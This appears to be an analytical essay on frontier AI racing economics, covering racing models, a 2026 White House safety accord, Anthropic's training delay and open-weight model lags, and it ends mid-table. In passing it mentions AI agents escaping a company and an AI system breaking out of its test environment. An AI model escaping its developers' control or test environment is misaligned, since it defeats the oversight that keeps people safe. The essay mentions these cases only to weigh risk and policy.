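In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to a firm of achieving artificial general intelligence turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

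A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Success is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not try. Now suppose that four equal firms are racing. A firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it expects −6. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects −5. Firms keep racing "because other firms are racing", as Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. (The example assumes that the others are just as dangerous after one firm leaves.)

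A firm in this position would welcome a rule that stopped all four, which could explain why executives who spend billions on AI also warn about it and ask for regulation. The number of firms also affects whether limiting their resources is wise. More resources for each firm always bring artificial general intelligence closer, but when there are few firms, the extra resources may also make it safer because each firm can do more safety work.

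Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint than Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model would suggest. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the firm could quietly speed up again.

### What a month of delay is worth

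The economist Li Gan quantifies the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, any developer's work can cause a catastrophe that would destroy whatever all the developers stood to gain. The model covers the takeoff period, which Gan defines as the time from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

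Each developer puts a share *x* of its compute into making models more capable and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles its pace. If a 50% share gets a developer through the takeoff period in 18 months, a share of *x* takes

*T* = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(0.5/*x*)) months.

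Halving the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and this risk accumulates the longer the model is in use. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

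Slowing down exposes people to dangerous models for longer, but it also gives researchers more time to learn how to make the next ones safe. The value of a month, *V*, is the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay. At 50% research, *V* is 0.083, so if every developer took a month longer, the risk would drop from 75% to about 73%. *V* shrinks as development slows, because researchers have already removed much of the hazard by then.

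A contest success function turns arrival dates into chances of winning the prize. Gan uses the logit form, in which developer *n* wins with probability

*p*ₙ = exp(−κ*T*ₙ) / Σ exp(−κ*T*ₘ),

where the sum runs over all the developers. The sensitivity κ is 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by 2.5. The winner gets a prize Π, and every developer that survives has a business worth *B* whether it wins or not. With three developers and Π = 3*B*, the prize makes up half of everything they stand to gain. Gan writes this share as π.

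Now let one of three level developers consider arriving a month later. Waiting costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff, because money that comes later is worth less (the discount rate, *r*). Its chance of winning also falls by a twentieth, from 33.3% to 31.7%. Since the prize is half of its expected payoff, that costs another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely. But only a third of the industry's hazard comes from this developer's own work, so its delay reduces the total by only *V*/3. It stops slowing down once *V*/3 has fallen to 2.75%, which is when *V* is about 8.3%. For *N* developers, the racing condition is

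*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If a common rule delays every developer by a month, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the hazard falls by the whole of *V*. The developers as a group would therefore keep slowing until *V* = *r*, or 0.25% a month.

Two forces separate these conditions. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the added risk that a developer's speed imposes on others and that it leaves out of its own reckoning. Gan also works out what happens when only one of them operates:

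| Forces at work | Value of a month at which developers stop slowing | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

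In the model, a research share of 0.06% does not stop progress completely, because compute keeps doubling every six months for nearly six years. By then, 0.06% of a developer's chips would do more work than all the chips it had at the start. Such sustained growth is a strong assumption. Developers forbidden to use new chips for research might buy far fewer of them, and then the same share would bring progress almost to a halt.

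If a milder common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by only 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the risk would still be 47%. Twelve months is the low end of the extra time Amodei hopes pacing would provide.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Removing the contest lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points separating the race from the common rule, or 91%. But if developers first had to count all the hazard they caused, perhaps because of some perfect form of liability, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest would then lower it from 33% to 6%, which is only 27 of the 69 points, or 39%.

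Both figures are correct. The two forces multiply each other, because a racing developer that counts only a third of its hazard will accept three times as much risk for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. Removing either force also removes their joint effect, so that effect counts toward whichever force is removed first. The average over the two orders is 65%, but a government choosing a policy would care more about which forces it could remove, and in what order.

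These percentages all describe a scenario, and nobody has measured most of its inputs. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then set κ to produce that split. The contest therefore explains most of the racing condition partly because Gan attributed to it whatever discounting and the hazard externality could not explain.

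If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is counted first, 20% when it is counted second, and 44% on average. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ gives a 50% research share, because a month of delay is worth so little that developers would go faster than that even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%. Someone who accepts those estimates can't use the model in this form to blame the contest for the speed of development.

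The result that a common rule lowers the risk is more robust. Gan finds it whether the risk at full speed is 25% or 75%, and whether the takeoff period lasts 18 months or 36. But it depends on safety research going well. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, and developers would not do it either while racing or under a common rule.

### One developer against a common rule

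Gan then holds one of the three developers to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best responses:

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

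In the top row, the restrained developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about 14 from removing the hazard of the developer's own work and only about four from its rivals slowing down. The rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% but finish just two months later than before.

The 14 points depend on the assumption that each developer causes a third of the hazard. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous, so a developer that was going to lose would remove no danger by being careful. The truth is probably between these two assumptions. An AI system that escapes from a company in third place could still do great harm, as OpenAI's escaped agents suggest on a small scale, but the most capable systems are likely to be the hardest to control.

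Rivals slow down in this example because their expected payoffs grow when one developer holds back. With that developer out of contention, each of the other two has about a 50% chance of winning. A month's delay now lowers a rival's chance by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when all three were level, which alone would make it hurry. But because its expected payoff is larger, the lost chance is a smaller share of that payoff, and the rival would lose more in a catastrophe. On balance, the winnings it loses from a month's delay fall from 2.5% of its expected payoff to 2.25%.

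When one developer slows slightly, its rivals slow too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller, so a smaller prize can make them speed up. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. With four it is 8, and at Gan's ratio the others would want to speed up, if they had any compute left to move into research. Whether one firm's credible commitment leads the others to slow therefore depends on how many firms there are and how much the prize matters to them.

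The model may be too pessimistic because it leaves out income from customers. A developer that moves chips out of research can sell the computing power, which would cover part of the cost of restraint if customers are waiting, as the cloud companies say they are. The model also fixes each developer's research share for the whole takeoff period, so a developer can't promise to stay slow only as long as its rivals do.

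### An accord that leaves speed alone

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is nearly the opposite of one developer's restraint, because it commits all five leading American developers to safety controls but doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. Despite its name, the accord covers current frontier models. President Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

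The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure their models don't hack into outside systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
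- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone else.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The text currently contains no penalties, though it allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reported, while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that this kind of self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

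Even if Congress turned all four layers into law, the pace would not change, because each developer would still gain as much as before by speeding up. In Gan's model, only a common rule on research or the immediate publication of every developer's findings slows the race.

The audits could still make the race less dangerous, for instance by getting companies to put more compute into safety. In the model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, a larger reduction than one developer achieves by nearly stopping its research. The reduction would be larger if developers didn't respond to the extra safety by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Developers also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once developers speed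 up.

Gan's figures don't predict the accord's effects, because the accord doesn't require companies to devote any particular share of compute to safety and Gan's model leaves out auditing. An auditor who caught an AI system breaking out of its test environment might prevent a disaster without changing any of the inputs to Gan's model. But the companies don't have to publish the audit results, so outsiders may never learn whether the audits are preventing disasters.

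### A six-week delay

Anthropic's delay slowed its own development but did not bind other developers. The company decided that its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it then had. "We therefore delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks," Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, mainly to have time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei added that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

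Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modeling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this slightly understates the effect.

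The estimate comes from a simulation in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The group compares when AI would reach dangerous capabilities with and without the delay, and reports the median difference across a wide range of assumptions. The difference is small mainly because the delay stops one training run, not the research around it. Anthropic's staff and models can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

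Anthropic's existing models were already speeding up its work. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Anthropic kept this advantage during the delay and lost only the additional speed that the next model would have provided.

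The earlier formula for waiting periods, *W*(1 − 1/*s*), shows roughly how small that addition must be. With a 42-day wait, a loss of two to three days implies that the next model makes research 5–8% faster. If the next model made research twice as fast, the loss would be 21 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on each new model being only a modest improvement on the last, which is less likely to hold as AI takes over more of the research.

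Other estimates from the AI Futures Project and its model suggest what longer-lasting measures might do. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's takeoff model to study waiting periods before a company uses a new AI system for its own research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimated the effect of capping the compute that AI companies use for capability research.

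| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
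| 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The table doesn't isolate the advantage of a common rule either, because a permanent cap is also much stricter than a single six-week delay. But it suggests that Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait, if continued, will affect the pace more than the delay that made the headlines.

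In Gan's model, the delay barely changes the risk of catastrophe. If one of three racing developers arrived six weeks late, the risk would fall from 75% to about 74%. If it arrived two or three days late, the risk would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The company's customers, however, may wait the full six weeks for a better model. Delay is therefore a poor way for a company to slow the frontier, since it can lose a large part of its commercial lead while barely changing the date on which AI becomes dangerous.

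Slowing the frontier was not the main purpose, however. If Anthropic uses the time to secure the model's weights, a rival will find it much harder to steal the model instead of building its own. None of the estimates counts this benefit, or the safety research that Anthropic may do in the meantime. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of Amodei's essay, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow its capabilities research more than the training delay does, because it takes people away from work that continued during the delay.

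Even if the leading company stopped completely, it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities only until the next company caught up. If the second-place company stopped for a year, that date would not change unless the leader slowed down in response. By Amodei's figures, another American company could catch up with the leader within a few months, and Chinese developers could usually do so within 6 to 12 months.

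## How long does a lead over open-weight models last?

Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months for Chinese developers is longer than most recent measurements. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can easily compare them with closed (private) models. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind on one broad index. On other tests, open-weight models have been as much as ten months behind.

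### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by picking a level of capability, finding the date when a closed model first reached it, and counting the time until an open-weight model did too. The result describes a lead that has already ended, and the current lead may turn out to be longer or shorter.

Suppose the best closed model scores 110 in April and 140 in July, and an open-weight model reaches 110 in September, a lag of five months. If open-weight models then gain five points a month, they will reach 140 in March, so the July model's lead lasts eight months. If the July model had scored only 115, its lead would have lasted three months.

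The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 337 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached this score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the closed frontier to 368. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, and counting to that date gives an initial lag of 52 days.

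Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a second Artificial Analysis index at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates of the lead in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has also published estimates, as have Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the software organization Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

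| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General capability (DeepSeek V4) | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability (GLM-5.2) | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
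| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 2 at release, 3 by December |

Some of the spread is measurement error. Closed models advance in jumps, so a small error in a score can change the lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have ranked just below OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before it. That lower score is within Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, which ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

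The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. Developers can train on public questions or close imitations of them, which may inflate open-weight models' scores more than closed models' scores. But private tests could exaggerate the gap, because some testers keep their questions secret by using outside companies to host Chinese models, and these companies occasionally run the models badly.

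CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 shows how much the choice can matter for a single model. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's, it was about level with GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek itself claimed less than its benchmarks implied: its technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Most of the difference came from three of CAISI's tests, the first three in this table:

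| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

To combine the tests, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

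1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI's analysis estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half of the time. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

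Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's chart as showing that the gap is widening, though CAISI wrote only that the United States tends to lead by roughly eight months. They objected that CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges, and that it ran the models with a simple set of tools instead of the more elaborate software that developers train them to use. They found that the gap on Epoch AI's index had stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Brand believes that open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

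### Kimi K3 and hacking

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was typical of the reaction. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven, so the coding result alone would imply a lag of weeks. Raschka's broader comparison put the model 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six.

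A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a large gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best closed models. The British and American institutes gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best closed models.

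Kimi K3 still beat the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps and had been the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. AISI had found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long attacks, an improvement on the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, and this next measurement was slightly worse for open-weight models.

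Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 had looked much better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Like DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3 did better on the benchmark its developer chose than on a wider set of tests.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of agents. However, these figures measure the time taken to match the first model of an era. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.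 The comparison also covers only three eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

Other measurements show no such trend. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a falling trend line on one index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date, but Dborin doubted the forecast because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The lags Raschka measured at each model's release also go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

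American open-weight developers are further behind. Their best model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

### How followers catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways developers with much less compute might keep up.

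Developers of open-weight models can do better research of their own. A shortage of compute encourages them to look for methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek has found several. But researchers need compute to test ideas, and some methods work better at larger scale, so the richest developers have an advantage in research too.

Trailing developers can also copy ideas. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying had not replaced research. Leading developers can also copy ideas from trailing ones, especially from their open-weight models.

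Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. A small model's size limits how much it can learn this way. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

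Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If the reduction were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could do as well as one with 40% of it that didn't use distillation, which would narrow the gap a great deal but not close it.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate is compatible with both views, because a fourfold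 saving could be the largest factor and still leave followers with much research to do.

Kimi's development offers some evidence about how much methods other than distillation matter. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot attributes the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Epoch AI argues that developers usually have to do this training themselves. But Moonshot has a reason to emphasise its own work, and the improvement could have built on abilities that K3 had gained from distillation.

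The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so their outputs would contain few good examples of hacking to learn from. But a developer can also weaken a model deliberately. Maier reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

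If a follower relies on distillation, a closed developer could extend its lead by keeping its best models from the public or by detecting customers who collect outputs in bulk. These measures would do much less against a follower that relies on its own research.

### What the lag leaves out

A lag of a given number of months means a larger difference in ability when models are improving faster. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open models lag by *L* months, closed models can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla's figures of 4.4 months for the lag and 5.5 for the doubling time give a ratio of 1.74. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the doubling time for software engineering at about four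 months, which would give a ratio of 2.1 for the same lag.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, but at 98% per step, that falls to 13%. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

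Open-weight models are often cheaper to run, so a customer may prefer one that is months behind. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attacks cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. The saving can be smaller than the difference in price per token, because a cheaper model may use more tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, but it used 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median model used 87 million. A model that costs half as much per token but uses 1.7 times as many tokens saves only about 14%.

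Published lags also start from a closed model's release, which may come long after training ends. The delay was 218 days for GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. If a closed developer keeps a model private for 114 days and an open-weight developer keeps its own private for 30, a public lag of 64 days means the open-weight developer reached the same capability 148 days later than the closed one.

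Customers also don't necessarily switch when an open-weight model catches up. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, but the firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They credit Anthropic's better surrounding products, and also think benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. In Mozilla's survey of developers, projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools for running open models.

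Other customers have already switched to open-weight models. In August 2026, open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter does not represent the whole market, since most people who use Claude don't go through it.

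## Does a shorter lead lower spending or raise it?

If a free model matches a closed one within months, the closed developer has less time to earn back what it spent on getting ahead. That could slow the race by making a lead a worse investment. It could also push closed developers to spend more, because they would have to regain their lead more often.

### The value of a lead

The value of a lead is the extra profit a developer earns each month by being ahead, multiplied by the months until a free model matches its model. Suppose two equal firms compete for a lead that brings in $2 billion a month for eight months. The prize is $16 billion, and in Tullock's raffle each firm spends a quarter of that, or $4 billion.

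If free models catch up in four months, the prize falls to $8 billion and each firm spends $2 billion on it. But the firms then compete for a new lead every four months instead of every eight, so each still spends $6 billion a year. In general, if being ahead brings in *m* a month and the lead lasts *L* months, each firm spends *mL*/4 on each contest and enters 12/*L* contests a year, for a total of 3*m* a year however long the lead lasts.

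This works only if firms can build new models as fast as their leads expire. Suppose each new generation takes six months. An eight-month lead then brings six months of extra profit, because the next contest ends it early, and each firm spends $6 billion a year. Annual spending per firm falls to $4 billion with a four-month lead and $2 billion with a two-month lead. Free models therefore reduce spending once they catch up faster than closed developers can produce a successor.

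Fixed costs can make spending drop suddenly. In the raffle, each of the two firms makes an average profit equal to what it spends, which is $4 billion when they compete for an eight-month lead. If each must also pay $3 billion for staff and data before it can compete, it still makes $1 billion. With a four-month lead, each would lose $1 billion, so one of the firms would do better to leave.

Profits can also outlast the lead. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, leads on benchmarks have a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but the cost of switching suppliers does not fade in the same way. Many companies have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software. If a tenth of the remaining customers left each month after a free model caught up, and the rest kept paying the same premium, the developer would collect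 another $18 billion. Halving the lead from eight months to four would then reduce the prize from $34 billion to $26 billion, or by less than a quarter.

### What customers will pay when a free model exists

A customer who can use a free model will pay a closed developer only for the difference in quality. Let *f*(*x*) be what a model that cost *x* to train is worth to all customers each month. If the best free model cost *x* and the closed one cost *y*, the closed developer can charge at most *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*). If it trains a better model at cost *z*, it can charge more by

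[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)] − [*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)] = *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*).

The free model no longer appears in the calculation. Likewise, one more dollar of training adds *f*′(*y*), the slope of *f* at *y*, whether the free model is good or bad.

Suppose a closed model is worth $10 billion a month to customers and an upgrade would be worth $12 billion. The upgrade costs $1.5 billion a month, and the developer's other costs are $3 billion. In billions of dollars a month:

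| | Free model worth 6 | Free model worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue without the upgrade | 4 | 2 |
| Revenue with the upgrade | 6 | 4 |
| Profit without the upgrade | 1 | −1 |
| Profit with the upgrade | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The upgrade adds half a billion dollars a month in both columns, so the better free model makes the developer poorer without giving it any reason to slow down. A developer that expected the losses to continue would leave the market, but while it stayed, it would spend as much on training as before.

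The return on an upgrade does fall if a free model is about to overtake the developer's current model. Suppose the free model is worth 8 now and will improve in four months. The upgrade brings in an extra $24 billion over a year if the free model reaches 10, $16 billion if it reaches 11, and $8 billion if it reaches 12. Small upgrades therefore lose their value first. Spending that takes the developer beyond the free model's new level still earns the full return, so the developer's best choice may be a much larger upgrade or none.

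These calculations leave out other closed developers. Two developers with identical models would undercut each other's prices even if no free model existed, so developers can charge a premium only where their models differ.

### More competitors and closer competition

Free models also make it cheaper to enter the race. Suppose a government values being level with the leader at 15, but catching up on its own would cost 20, so it stays out. If a published model cuts the cost to 10, the government has a reason to compete. Free models might also do little to reduce what the government hopes to gain, because it wants military strength or independence more than revenue.

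Closer competition can also make existing rivals try harder. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argue in *Competition and Innovation* that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much more it would earn after innovating than it earns now. Suppose a leader earns 8, a follower earns nothing, and two level firms earn 5 each. A level firm gains 3 by pulling ahead, and a follower gains 5 by drawing level. If fiercer competition reduces the leader's profit to 7 and the level firms' profits to 1 each, a level firm gains 6 by pulling ahead, but a follower gains only 1 by drawing level. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and followers less.

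They tested this on 311 British-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition until the average margin was down to about 5%, then fell, forming an inverted U. The pattern held when they used privatisations, the European single market and rulings against monopolies to isolate changes in competition that had little to do with innovation. When they used research spending instead of patents, the pattern was not statistically significant, partly because fewer companies had reported their spending. The study is therefore better evidence about innovation than about spending.

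In the pricing example, a free model reduces a developer's profit by the same amount whether or not the developer upgrades, so it gives the developer no new reason to escape competition. It would do so only if it put at risk the profits that developers earn without being ahead, perhaps from customers who haven't compared suppliers.

The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can show how much this matters. In that model, developers race harder when the winner's prize is large compared with the business that every surviving developer keeps. Li Gan ran the model with different prize shares and numbers of developers, and free models could plausibly cause each of these changes:

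| Change from the three-developer race | Compute used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
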